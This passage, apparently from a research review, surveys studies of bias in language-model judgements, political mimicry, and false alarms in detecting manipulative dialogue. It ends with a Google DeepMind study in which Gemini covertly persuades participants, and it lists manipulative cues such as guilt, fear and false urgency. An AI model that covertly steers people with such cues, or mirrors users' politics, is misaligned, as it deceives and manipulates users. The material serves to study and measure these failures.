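An author's nationality can also affect how credible a model finds a statement. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had four models write 4,800 short statements on 24 topics, such as lockdowns, healthcare and the war in Ukraine. The models were OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, xAI's Grok 2 and Mistral. Each model then rated how far it agreed with every statement under ten conditions, for a total of 192,000 ratings. In one condition, the prompt gave no author. In others, it attributed the statement to an AI model, to a person, or to a person from China, France or the United States.

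When no author was given, average agreement was above 90% for every pairing of rater and writer. Agreement fell in all four models when the prompt attributed the statements to a person from China. DeepSeek Reasoner, a Chinese model, had the largest drop, about 6 percentage points across all topics. On international relations, its agreement fell by 24 points and Grok 2's by 14. The drop was under 3 points for o3-mini and was not statistically significant for Mistral.

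One statement argued that Taiwan should be recognised as an independent state. DeepSeek gave it 85% when the author was described as "a person" and 0% when the author was described as "a person from China". It reasoned that a Chinese person should be expected to support the One-China principle, under which Taiwan is part of China. This explanation suggests that DeepSeek used the author's nationality to infer what the author ought to believe, then marked the statement down for saying something else.

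Americans could be treated in the same way. Grok 2 gave 95% to a statement in favour of universal public healthcare, but 0% when it was attributed to someone from the United States, because the proposal did not match the American system. Germani and Spitale therefore doubt that hostility to Chinese people is the explanation. They think the models rate a statement as if its author shared their government's views. They also think later training may have made models cautious about official positions.

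The result is unfair to people who disagree with their governments, even if the models have no hostility towards anyone. The models give a Chinese supporter of Taiwanese independence less credit for an argument than they would give a stranger of unknown nationality. The inference is also irrelevant, since the models were rating a statement and not guessing who wrote it. If the mother lived in Lahore and told her son that he was free to live wherever he liked, the same shortcut might lead a chatbot to doubt that she meant it.

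The examples with scores of zero are extreme cases. The average effects were much smaller and varied by topic. DeepSeek agreed slightly more with statements about the war in Gaza when the author was Chinese, and there was no visible penalty on environmental topics.

A more recent experiment found almost no average penalty for a Chinese name. In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) asked GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon to score the writing in four of his own texts from 0 to 10. Only the filename changed, for example from "Document_from_Sergey" to "Document_from_Chen". Each model scored each combination of text and filename 152 times. On average, Claude and Gemini scored "Chen" 0.05 points lower than "Sergey", and GPT showed no detectable difference.

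But the effects on individual texts were larger than these averages and went in both directions, so an author could still lose marks because of a name. With Gemini, the name "Chen" raised the score of an exam answer about economics by 0.24 points and lowered that of an extract from a popular book by 0.35. With Claude, it raised the exam answer's score by 0.22 and lowered that of an article about chess by 0.28. In a second experiment with 90 AI-written texts and a wider set of filenames, about 82% of the variation that the filenames caused in Claude's scores depended on the particular text, compared with about 37% for GPT and Gemini.

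These results do not prove that the bias Germani and Spitale found has faded, because a surname in a filename is a weaker cue than a stated nationality, and writing quality is a less political topic than Taiwan. "Sergey" is also a foreign name to most English speakers, so the comparison is little evidence of how "Chen" would fare against "Emily".

### How much of the change is noise

A verdict can also change for reasons unrelated to identity. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) measured this with 2,939 posts from the same Reddit forum and four models: GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen 2.5 72B. The models chose among five verdicts, including "no one at fault" and "everyone at fault". When the researchers asked the same question three times, the models changed their verdict at least once for 4% to 13% of posts.

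They then edited the posts without changing the conflict. The table shows how often the verdict changed, averaged over the four models.

| Change | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Removing a sentence, or changing or adding a trivial detail | 7.5% |
| Adding a remark that makes the narrator look better or worse | 10.8% |
| Retelling the story from another point of view or without the forum's jargon | 24.3% |
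| Asking for the explanation before the verdict | 22.8% |
| Moving the instructions to a separate system message | 22.5% |
| Giving no instructions and inferring a verdict from the advice | 55.0% |

The last three figures come from a smaller sample with equal numbers of four kinds of verdict. This sample contained more contested cases than the forum does, so the figures probably exaggerate how often the format would matter for a typical post. Verdicts that no one was at fault were especially unstable, with 54% changing across all the edits to the posts, compared with 9% of verdicts that blamed only the other person.

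By comparison, the 5% to 19% of verdicts that flipped in Sharma and colleagues' study do not look remarkable, and the study's own repeat tests support this. When GPT-5 mini judged the same text five times, 90% to 93% of its verdicts matched the majority, so two of them chosen at random would differ about 10% to 20% of the time. Changing someone's gender flipped 10.7% of its verdicts, which may be no more than asking again would have flipped. For Llama, the most consistent model, the same calculation gives at most 4%, slightly below its 5.2% flip rate.

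The direction of the flips is much better evidence of bias than their number. Of GPT-5 mini's 4,828 flips, 3,502 favoured women, a split far too uneven to be chance. The net effects therefore measure the average effect of gender better than the flip rates do.

But irrelevant details can also shift verdicts in a consistent direction. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, placed short anecdotes before moral questions, some pleasant (such as a picnic) and some unpleasant (such as a bad smell). The unpleasant ones made three small models judge other people's conduct more harshly. When judging Reddit conflicts, Gemma 3 4B became 7 percentage points more likely to blame everyone involved, while GPT-4.1 showed no significant change. A consistent shift can therefore come from the mood of a text as well as from someone's identity.

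The way narrators talk about themselves also affects whether models blame them. In one of van Nuenen and Sachdeva's examples, a man questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink tea because caffeine made her anxious. Three of the four models originally said no one was at fault. When the researchers replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four blamed him. Across all the posts, adding a line like this increased blame of the narrator by 1.9 percentage points, and adding that most people thought the narrator had overreacted increased it by 4.3 points.

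So a narrator could get a worse verdict for sounding too sure of himself or for honestly reporting other people's criticism. This could disadvantage people from families or cultures where self-criticism is considered polite, but the study did not compare groups.

The format of the question affects how far any of these results apply to ordinary chats. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva gave the models only the story, with no request for a verdict, the share of answers that blamed the narrator alone fell from 38% to 9%. The models mostly offered support and practical advice. Researchers who request a verdict may therefore find gender differences in blame that a user would never see stated outright. In ordinary chats, these might appear as differences in sympathy and tone, like those Si and colleagues measured.

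### Judging without identity cues

An obvious remedy is to tell the model to ignore who the people are. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, tested this with 65 yes-or-no decisions about a person, such as whether to approve a loan. They wrote eight versions of each, covering two genders and four racial groups, and a "blind" version that mentioned neither. They measured how strongly a model leaned towards "yes" by its log odds:

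$$\text{response} = \log \frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{no})}$$

The table shows how far the answers were, on average, from the answer to the blind version. A difference of 3.85 is large enough to turn an even chance of "yes" into a 98% chance, but it may not change a decision that was already clear.

| Instruction | Qwen 2.5 7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
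| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you did not know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Consider only a redacted copy, shown later in the same chat | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Every instruction moved the answers further from the blind ones. The first three instructions reduced the average differences between groups, though both models still favoured Black people. With the redacted copy, the researchers could no longer detect any consistent difference by race or gender. That is an improvement for someone worried only about discrimination, because an error that affects every group equally is not a bias against any of them. But the models were not following the instruction to answer as they would have without the information. GPT-4.1 slightly favoured men in a scholarship decision, but when it was asked to imagine not knowing the applicant's gender, it favoured women more strongly. Shaw and colleagues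 also found that telling models to ignore irrelevant context did not reliably help, and it made some of them more sensitive to that context.

Removing the information before the model sees it does work. Christian and Mazor gave the models a tool for sending a redacted question to a fresh copy of themselves, which had no access to the original conversation and so could not respond to the removed details. The models mostly accepted the copy's answer but sometimes overruled it, including to side with the user.

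The models seldom used the tool without prompting. GPT-4.1 used it in 24% of cases when told to ignore race and gender, and almost never when told simply not to discriminate. When redacting, it never stated the person's race or gender, but it left in a "he" or "she" in a third of its requests after the "ignore" instruction. A developer could avoid both problems by having separate software redact every question first. Popov similarly suggests scrambling filenames and other labels before a model scores a document.

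Redaction has limits even when the software works perfectly. Dialect, hobbies and the subject of a conversation can all suggest who someone is, and removing them would mean rewriting most of the text. Some models also treat a user as white or male when nothing suggests otherwise, so hiding identity doesn't necessarily make their judgements neutral. Everyone would then get the treatment that the model gives its default user, which is more equal but not always better.

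Popov also suggests averaging repeated scores from several models. This would reduce random variation and any biases that differ between models. It would not have removed the gender bias in Sharma and colleagues' study, because all four models were biased in the same direction.

Some disputes also make no sense without the identities of the people involved. If a woman says that a colleague mocked her headscarf, a judge who doesn't know her religion or the colleague's exact words can't tell what happened. Sharma and colleagues had a similar problem when they swapped genders in posts. They told GPT-4o to reject a post if the conflict made sense only for one gender, and to move a pregnancy to another character if the swap would have made a man pregnant.

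The phone call is a borderline case. Software could remove the mother's city without losing anything she said. Removing gender is harder, because she told him that a *son's* place is with his family. Changing "son" to "child" would hide the possibility that she expects more of him than of his sister, which he might reasonably resent. Her views on family duty are even harder to remove because, on Noggle's account of manipulation, they are evidence of whether she was sincere.

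When a detail may be relevant, a user can leave it in and check whether it changes the verdict. The son could describe the same call in several new chats, sometimes as a son and sometimes as a daughter, and compare the answers. If the chatbot regularly excused the mother of a son and condemned the mother of a daughter, he would know that gender was affecting its judgement, though he would still have to decide which verdict was fair.

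## Whose values models reflect, and how they treat people who disagree

Whether a mother manipulated her grown son depends partly on what adult children owe their parents, and people disagree about that. A chatbot's reply could reflect values it picked up in training or shift towards the user's values. It could also give better help to users who share the son's view than to those who share his mother's. Researchers test for these problems separately, because a model can pass one test and fail another.

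Suppose a son and his mother disagree about what grown children owe their parents. One chatbot tells everybody that they owe nothing, but will help either the son or his mother write a good letter arguing their side. Its values are one-sided, but they don't depend on the user, and it is equally useful to both. Another chatbot tells the son he owes his mother nothing and tells her he owes her a great deal. It favours neither view on average and helps both equally well, but its answer depends on who is asking.

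### Comparing a model's answers with a population's

Researchers usually study which values a model expresses by giving it questions from a survey that many people have already answered. They most often use the World Values Survey, which asks people in dozens of countries about religion, family, work, morality and politics. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) compares four models' answers to 101 questions based on this survey with the answers of people in 13 countries.

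Suppose a question asks whether adult children have a duty to care for their parents, with four possible answers. The researchers space the answers evenly from 0 ("strongly agree") to 1 ("strongly disagree"). In an imaginary country, 40% of people strongly agree, 30% agree, 20% disagree and 10% strongly disagree. If the model answers "disagree", its gap from the population is the average distance between its answer and theirs:

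$$0.4 \times \tfrac{2}{3} + 0.3 \times \tfrac{1}{3} + 0.2 \times 0 + 0.1 \times \tfrac{1}{3} = 0.4$$

If the model changes its answer to "agree" when the user mentions coming from this country, the gap falls to about 0.27. Wedgwood and colleagues call this reduction directional alignment:

$$\text{alignment} = d(B, H) - d(R, H)$$

Here *B* is the model's answer in English with no country mentioned, *R* is its new answer, *H* is the spread of human answers and *d* is the gap. In the example, alignment is about 0.13. A negative value means the model moved away from the population. The gap can't reach zero unless everyone in the country agrees, because the model gives only one answer.

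The table shows the average alignment for four ways of asking.

| Prompt | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local language, no country | −0.005 | −0.010 | 0.012 | −0.034 |
| User states their country | 0.007 | 0.018 | 0.038 | −0.007 |
| Model answers as if from the country | 0.031 | 0.019 | 0.059 | 0.020 |
| Model predicts the answer of someone from the country | 0.073 | 0.019 | 0.075 | 0.034 |

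Most of these changes were small compared with the starting gaps, which were between about 0.31 and 0.37. Asking in the local language moved three of the four models' answers slightly further from those of the people who speak it. GPT-5.4 came much closer to a population's answers when it had to predict them than when a user merely mentioned the country. It evidently has some knowledge of what people in these countries think, but doesn't adopt their views for every user from those countries. That is not necessarily a fault, since a user from Jordan who asks a moral question has not asked what most Jordanians believe.

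The predictions improved most on religion and were worse on trust in institutions. GPT-5.4, for example, failed to predict the unusually high trust that Chinese respondents reported. Predictions also improved little for answers from Britain, Canada and the United States, where the necessary adjustments were smaller and more selective.

In *Multilingual != Multicultural*, an earlier study of older models, Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025) tried to capture the spread of opinion that a single answer leaves out. They had models imagine surveying a group of people, then compared the share of imagined respondents in favour of each topic with the share in the real survey. Google's Gemma models matched local values better as their language skills improved, but OpenAI's models showed no such pattern outside English, so a model that writes good Danish does not necessarily express Danish values.

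### Differences within countries

National averages hide disagreement among people in the same country. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, compared ten models with 50,116 individual respondents to the European Social Survey, which covered 29 European countries and Israel in 2023 and 2024. They avoided the World Values Survey partly because its questions and published results are probably in the models' training data.

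They asked each model every question 20 times and took its most common answer. For a question with *R* possible answers, the similarity between a person's answer *a*ₚ and the model's answer *a*ₘ is

$$1 - \frac{|a_p - a_m|}{R}$$

A person's overall score is their average across the questions. Averaged over the ten models, people in Sweden scored 0.09 higher than people in Bulgaria, or just under half a step per question on a five-point scale. Protestants scored 0.05 higher than Muslims. People who felt most comfortable about their household income scored 0.04 higher than those who felt least comfortable, and scores also rose with education. Residents of farms and the countryside scored higher than residents of big cities, so not every difference favoured the groups people tend to associate with technology.

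The gap between religious groups may come largely from questions about gender equality and same-sex couples, on which most models either support equal rights or refuse to answer. The main analysis also left out eight questions that at least one model never answered, many of them controversial, so it may have missed some of the sharpest disagreements. The score also favors models that pick the middle of the scale, because a middle answer is never very far from anyone's. Claude Opus 4.7, which had the highest average similarity (0.745), tended to do this. Wightman and colleagues found that people's tendency to give extreme answers did not explain the main differences between groups.

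They then tested whether the differences between countries arose because people in some countries are more educated, wealthier or less religious. Reweighting the samples to give every country a similar mix of people barely reduced the differences. Country alone explained between 7% and 28% of the variation in individual scores, depending on the model. Adding 15 personal characteristics raised this to between 28% and 43%, leaving more than half unexplained. A user's country, religion, income and education would therefore reveal little about how far the user's values are from a chatbot's.

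### Mimicking the user's politics

A model's political answers also depend on how the user asks. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) use the term "ideological mimicry" for a model's shift towards the political position that a user's message suggests. They tested seven open-weight models, which anyone can download, and three closed models on ten topics, including immigration, abortion and gun control, in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia.

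In one experiment, researchers replaced politically loaded terms with the other side's terms, for example changing "undocumented migrants" to "illegal immigrants". This changed the models' positions by an average of 0.74 points on a five-point scale. In another, they varied the assumptions in the questions, for example that immigrants put pressure on public services or that they help the economy grow. The models' positions differed by an average of 1.14 points.

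Changing the terms reversed which side a model supported in 16.9% of pairs for the open-weight models and 4.2% for the closed ones. The closed models varied widely on multiple-choice questions, where GPT-6 Luna reversed its position in 20.9% of pairs and Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did so in less than 1%. Reversals were less common in free answers than in multiple-choice ones, at 9.8% compared with 24.0% for the open-weight models.

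Some of this movement may be reasonable, since "illegal" and "undocumented" do not mean quite the same thing. The multiple-choice results for assumptions are harder to interpret, because the models rated their agreement with two different statements, one from each side. A model that tends to agree with any statement would appear to change its political views, even if it had no tendency to adopt the user's.

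The experiment with user biographies avoids both problems because it kept the question the same. Answers to liberal and conservative users differed by 0.83 to 1.48 points in the open-weight models, 0.61 in Claude Haiku 5.5 and 0.68 in GPT-6 Luna. Gemini produced too few usable answers to include, and it failed to answer conservative users more often than liberal ones. The user's race, gender, age and education had little effect, so on these questions the models responded mainly to what users said they believed. Haiku almost never reversed its position when the terms changed but still moved towards the user's stated politics, so one test is not enough.

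One side's terms and assumptions also moved the models' answers further than the other side's did. Compared with neutral survey questions, the shifts were 0.74 and 0.23 points. The larger shift was towards the positions that models also favoured when the user was liberal, so mimicry could give liberal users more agreement than conservative ones, even though it operates in both directions.

Users can reveal their politics without stating them. In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025) gave ChatGPT (running GPT-4o) four opinions typical of either Republican or Democratic voters, on guns, abortion, vaccination and diversity programmes. They stored these opinions either in the user's custom instructions or in ChatGPT's memory, which carries information between chats, and then asked eight other questions in new chats.

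The opinions in the users' custom instructions made no clear difference to which recent news and scientific developments ChatGPT reported. But when asked how to improve America, it recommended finishing border barriers and expanding local school choice to the user with Republican instructions. It recommended registering voters automatically and investing in clean energy to the Democratic user, though neither user had mentioned immigration, voting or energy.

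This study was small, with only one answer to most questions in each condition, so chance could explain some of the contrasts. The researchers also measured overlap in wording, as the share of all the distinct words in a pair of answers that appeared in both. The overlap between the two Republican versions averaged 0.23, no higher than the 0.24 between Republican and Democratic versions that stored opinions the same way. ChatGPT's answers with no stored opinions overlapped more with the Democratic versions (0.31 and 0.32) than with the Republican ones (0.25 and 0.26). This fits the finding that models' default answers lean left, but word overlap is a crude measure of political similarity.

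ChatGPT also seemed to save one user's opinions to memory more readily than the other's. Once it had saved the Democratic user's view on abortion, it saved that user's support for diversity programmes after a single message. It had not saved the Republican user's opposition to these programmes after 20 messages, and did so only when told to. The test used one account for each side, so the difference may have been an accident, but it raises the question of whether people with different politics get the same service.

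### Paired political prompts

Anthropic, which makes Claude, tests it for political bias by asking for the same kind of help from opposite sides. *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. One pair concerns Democratic and Republican healthcare policies. The nine task types include arguing for a position, writing a persuasive essay, telling a story, evaluating evidence, giving an opinion and being funny.

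Claude Sonnet 4.5 judges the answers on three measures. Even-handedness is the share of pairs in which both answers are helpful, with similar depth and strength of evidence. A pair would fail if one side got three detailed paragraphs and the other got a few bullet points. The opposing perspectives score is the share of answers that acknowledge counterarguments, and the refusal score is the share that decline the request. The judge estimates a probability for each, and Anthropic counts anything above 0.5 as a yes. An even-handedness score of 95% therefore means that 95% of pairs passed, which doesn't imply that the two sides got help of almost identical quality.

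In November 2025, the even-handedness scores were 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4. Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views in 46% of its answers and Sonnet 4.5 in 35%. Llama 4 had the highest refusal rate, at 9%. The comparison was not entirely fair, because Anthropic gave its own models instructions that encourage even-handedness but gave GPT-5 and Gemini no such instructions. Anthropic acknowledges that these instructions can make a substantial difference.

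Later Claude models have scored higher. In Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026), Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3% without special instructions, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5, and its refusal rate was 2.1%, down from 5.1%. Much of the improvement was in funny stories that argue for a position and in attempts to persuade the user. Small differences between releases may not mean much, because Anthropic has changed details of the grading, which slightly altered older models' scores. Scores this close to 100% also leave little room to measure further progress.

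#### Models grading models

The grader was a Claude model, so it may have favoured Claude's responses. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), which uses the same 1,350 pairs, treats its own results as only directional because the grader may favour text from a related model. The Claude grader showed no crude favouritism in Anthropic's results, where it rated Gemini and Grok slightly above both Claude models. Anthropic also had GPT-5 grade a sample, and the two graders agreed on even-handedness for 92% of pairs. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed only 85% of the time.

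Claude and GPT-5 would often agree by chance because most pairs pass, which makes their 92% agreement less impressive. If two graders each passed 90% of pairs at random, they would agree 82% of the time. Claude and GPT-5 disagreed most about Llama 4, the model with the lowest score. According to an appendix to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer only said that the issue was complex, or in which one side got a more persuasive case. Claude graded these pairs as failures, and its stricter reading seems closer here to what the test is meant to measure.

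Agreement between models cannot rule out a shared bias. If both graders rated liberal arguments as slightly more convincing, they could pass the same unbalanced pairs of answers. People with different politics would have to read the answers to detect this.

#### Equal help and political leaning

Another objection is that a model could write equally good essays for both sides and still favour one when a user asks an open question. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) provide evidence of this in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*. They had 7,434 Americans rate answers to questions, mostly based on real Reddit posts, about 20 divisive issues. The raters didn't know which model had written each answer. The default answers of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick got more approval on average from the liberal side than the conservative side. Grok 4.1's answers had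 no consistent lean.

These were mostly newer versions than those Anthropic compared, and approval does not directly measure a model's position. Still, Claude and Gemini had done very well on paired prompts, so equal engagement is poor evidence that a model's ordinary answers are balanced. Mimicry could improve a model's score, because a model that enthusiastically supports whatever position the user suggests will help both sides equally well.

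Anthropic's paired prompts do measure something users need. A conservative student who asks for an essay against gun control is entitled to a good one, whatever view the model would give if asked. Anthropic acknowledges that other measures of political bias might give quite different results, and that the test covers mainly American politics and single questions. Many of the test's prompts are also more polite than what people type. Stray and colleagues found that people approved less of answers to politically charged questions than of answers to neutral ones on the same issues.

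The difference may also be in tone. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) pairs subjects such as Obama and Reagan, or socialism and capitalism, and has a model argue both for and against each. It scores sentiment separately from helpfulness, so it can detect a colder tone even when the answers are equally thorough. People may disagree, though, about whether Obama and Reagan deserve the same tone.

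### What models should aim for

Each of these tests depends on a view of how a model should treat people who disagree. The model could stay neutral, adapt to each user's values, or take a position while being open about the disagreement.

#### Neutrality

Anthropic argues that models should be neutral because one that argues more persuasively for one side fails to respect the user's independence. It wants Claude to describe each side's views in terms that side would accept. Stray and colleagues add that people with opposing views benefit from having a source of information they all trust. They also appeal to the philosopher John Rawls's idea that people should choose fair rules without knowing their own position in society. Someone who did not know which side they would be on would have reason to want a model that treated both sides well.

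Stray and colleagues turn this into a definition that researchers can test. If *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the two sides' approval of an answer *y*, the neutral answer is

$$y^* = \arg\min_{y \in \mathcal{P}} |s_1(y) - s_2(y)|$$

where 𝒫 contains only answers that no alternative could improve on for one side without losing approval from the other. Suppose the two sides give one answer 0.90 and 0.30, a second 0.70 and 0.68, and a third 0.50 each. The third is perfectly equal, but both sides prefer the second, so the second is the neutral answer. This rules out a refusal that everyone dislikes equally.

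In the experiment, the answers that most often met this standard had a short paragraph for each side and ended by acknowledging the trade-offs. The two sides' approval of these answers differed by less than 5% on average. At least in a survey, people liked them almost as much as answers that took their own side, with approval less than 10% lower.

But approval doesn't show that an answer is true, and both sides may like one that leaves out an awkward fact, so Stray and colleagues limit their definition to disputes about values. In practice, facts and values are hard to separate. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* notes that a model focused on accuracy can look biased when the facts support one side. Governments may also define neutrality to suit themselves. Axios reports that a US order requiring government suppliers to provide unbiased chatbots defines bias partly by the administration's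 own position on issues such as diversity programmes.

#### Adaptation

The first argument for adapting to a user's values is that no default is free of values. Wightman and colleagues' results suggest that a model that gives everyone the same answers will express values closer to those of wealthier and better-educated Europeans. Adapting can also serve the aim of neutrality, which is to respect the user's independence. A user who asks for advice that takes her faith seriously will have to live with her decision, so adapting to her respects that independence.

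As with health advice, this is a reason to use what she has said about herself, not to guess her values from her country or religion. The argument also doesn't extend easily from personal choices to public questions. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues worry that people on opposite sides of an issue will get different accounts of it that reinforce what they already believe, though they did not test whether this happens. For politics, the risk is still a good reason to separate the user's goals, which a model can serve, from the model's description of the evidence, which should not change from user to user.

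#### Openness about disagreement

A model can also answer the question while making clear which value judgement the answer rests on and how people with other values would see it. This may be more useful than neutrality to someone who has to decide, because a balanced list of considerations can fail to help them choose. If the model has a leaning anyway, this approach is also more honest than a neutral tone, since users can allow for a bias they know about. Stray and colleagues mention research on conflict resolution in which mediators with close ties to the conflict were sometimes effective. They suggest studying whether people with different views could trust an AI that was openly aligned with one of them.

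A model that is open about its values may still describe them wrongly. Models seldom reveal what they have inferred about a user when asked directly, and they may be no better at reporting which values shaped an answer. A chatbot that talks to millions of people could also influence them even if it labels its opinions. Neutrality therefore seems the safer default on contested political questions, where the same opinion would reach voters on every side.

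The best aim for a chatbot also depends on whether the user wants advice or a judgement. It has good reason to work from the son's stated values when he asks whether to move home, but not when he asks it to judge his mother. If he asks for a judgement, a good reply would give the same assessment it would give his mother, explain that this assessment depends on whether he deserves to feel guilty, and describe how someone with a stronger sense of family duty would see the call.

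## How models decide that persuasion is manipulative

The son's question about his mother has no agreed answer, but researchers who test models on questions like it need one. They usually write a definition of manipulation, have people label conversations by it, and count how often a model's judgements match the labels. Bias can enter at each of these stages, and if it enters through the definition or the labels, a model that shares the bias may score higher.

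### Human labels for film dialogue

*MentalManip* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) labels 4,000 conversations between pairs of film characters, and much of the later research uses these labels. The paper counts language as manipulative if it influences or controls someone's state of mind or perceptions for the speaker's own benefit. The influence doesn't have to be hidden or make anyone reason badly. Under this definition, whether the phone call is manipulative depends partly on whether the mother wants her son home for her own sake or for his father's. Her motive doesn't settle the question under the definitions given by Noggle, Barnhill, or Susser and colleagues.

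Most film dialogue contains no manipulation, so the researchers first searched for likely cases. They collected 175 phrases from websites about what manipulative people say, such as "you are too sensitive" and "you would do it if you love me". They also had GPT-4 Turbo flag dialogues, then read 1,378 of the flagged ones and judged 914 harmless. They used all 1,378 to train a smaller classifier, which found more candidates.

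Seventeen college students, 14 women and 3 men, labelled the candidates, with three students reading each one. Pairs of annotators gave the same answer roughly 83% of the time. But about 70% of the dialogues ended up with the label "manipulative", and two people who labelled at random in that proportion would agree about 58% of the time. Fleiss' kappa is a measure of agreement that corrects for this:

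$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}} \approx \frac{0.83 - 0.58}{1 - 0.58} \approx 0.60$$

A value of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Wang, Yang and colleagues report 0.596, which they describe as moderate and expected for such a subjective judgement.

Pairs of women agreed 82% of the time, mixed pairs 83%, and pairs of men 91%. Mixed pairs agreed about as often as pairs of women, so there is no sign that men and women had very different standards. But only three annotators were men, which is far too few to settle the question. Overall agreement could also hide disagreement about a particular kind of case, such as a woman putting pressure on a man. The researchers did not compare annotators by ethnicity or cultural background.

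The annotators reported problems of their own. Some recognised the films, so they knew more than was in the dialogue. Sometimes both characters seemed manipulative. After long sessions, annotators became so alert to manipulation that they struggled to keep a balanced view.

### How often models flag harmless conversations

When Wang, Yang and colleagues tested GPT-4 Turbo on the finished dataset, it still flagged as manipulative 312 (35%) of the 899 dialogues that all three annotators had called harmless. Llama 2 13B flagged 879 of them. GPT-4 often misclassified swearing and other toxic language as manipulation.

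The standard scores can make this problem hard to see. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhanced Detection of Conversational Mental Manipulation Through Advanced Prompting Techniques*, reported a precision of 0.741 and a recall of 0.952 for GPT-4o. Precision is the share of flagged dialogues that were manipulative, and recall is the share of manipulative dialogues that the model flagged. Neither gives the share of harmless dialogues that it flagged, but the scores fit a test set of 399 manipulative and 184 harmless dialogues from MentalManip, so the missing figure follows from them:

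- Correct flags: 0.952 × 399 ≈ 380
- All flags: 380 / 0.741 ≈ 513
- False flags: 513 − 380 = 133
- Share of harmless dialogues flagged: 133 / 184 ≈ 72%

GPT-4o's verdicts were correct 74% of the time. A program that called every dialogue manipulative would have been correct 68% of the time.

Telling GPT-4o to reason step by step, without giving it any examples, raised the share of harmless dialogues it flagged as manipulative to about 77%. When Yang and colleagues read its explanations, they found that it treated informal or fragmented speech, ordinary conflict and vague replies as signs of manipulation. If it does the same in real conversations, people could be judged manipulative because of how they talk.

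Error counts can also mislead when one kind of dialogue is more common. Ma, Na and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Conversational Mental Manipulation with Intent-Aware Prompting*, found that GPT-4 missed 187 manipulative dialogues and wrongly flagged 96 harmless ones. They concluded that its rate of missed manipulation was almost twice its rate of false alarms. But their sample had more than twice as many manipulative dialogues as harmless ones. GPT-4 missed about 31% of the manipulative dialogues and flagged about 35% of the harmless ones, so it was slightly more likely to misjudge a harmless dialogue.

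The models would probably flag everyday conversation less often than these rates suggest. The researchers chose dialogues that looked suspicious, so even the harmless ones were hard to classify. MentalManip's standard prompt also required a "yes" or "no" without defining manipulation, so some of the models' errors may reflect a different definition of manipulation rather than a failure to understand the dialogue.

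### Newer datasets and models

Film characters speak more dramatically than most people, so later researchers have used other sources. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Large Language Models for Mental Manipulation Detection*, built ReaMent, a set of 5,000 conversations from unscripted web videos. Twelve students labelled them with a kappa of 0.52. Khanna, Seth and colleagues (2025), in *SELF-PERCEPT*, used 220 group conversations from *Survivor*, a reality show whose contestants have reasons to manipulate one another. Their five annotators reached a kappa of 0.429. Annotators have therefore not agreed more about less scripted speech than about film scripts.

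Gao and colleagues tested newer models on film dialogue, web videos and courtroom exchanges. The table shows each model's false positive rate (the share of harmless conversations it flagged) and false negative rate (the share of manipulative conversations it missed). Both rates are derived from the published precision, recall and test-set sizes.

| Model | Film: false positive / false negative | Web video: false positive / false negative | Court: false positive / false negative |
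|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Chat | 80% / 4% | 85% / 6% | 5% / 54% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 64% / 8% | 57% / 29% | 1% / 60% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82% / 1% | 84% / 6% | 4% / 60% |

The same models that labelled nearly all film dialogue manipulative missed more than half of the manipulation in courtroom exchanges. They may associate manipulation with emotional or informal speech, as Yang and colleagues suspected of GPT-4o, and so miss it in formal questioning. Different labelling standards could also explain part of the contrast, and the courtroom data included only 81 harmless exchanges. Whatever the cause, a model's false positive rate in one setting is a poor guide to its rate in another.

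All three models were at least a year old by late 2026, and more capable ones may do better. Training on human labels also helps. After Gao and colleagues trained Phi-3.5-mini, a small model, on such labels, it flagged 23% of the harmless web conversations and missed 17% of the manipulative ones. But this training teaches a model to match its annotators' judgements, so it can reproduce their biases too.

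### Manipulation by a chatbot

In a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro as the persuader in nine experiments with 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. Participants gave an opinion on a public policy or on a choice between two investment funds or two health supplements. About a third then read cards that favoured one side. The others had at least five exchanges with Gemini, which had hidden instructions to push them in one direction.

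The researchers instructed Gemini to use manipulative cues in half of these conversations. In the rest, they gave it only a covert goal and told it not to deceive anyone or invent facts. Participants then gave their opinion again and decided whether to act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus. The charities, funds and supplements were fictitious, and the researchers explained the study to participants afterwards.

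A second model searched the policy conversations for eight cues:

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- maligning an outside group
- raising doubts about the people and institutions around the participant
- raising doubts about the participant's own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

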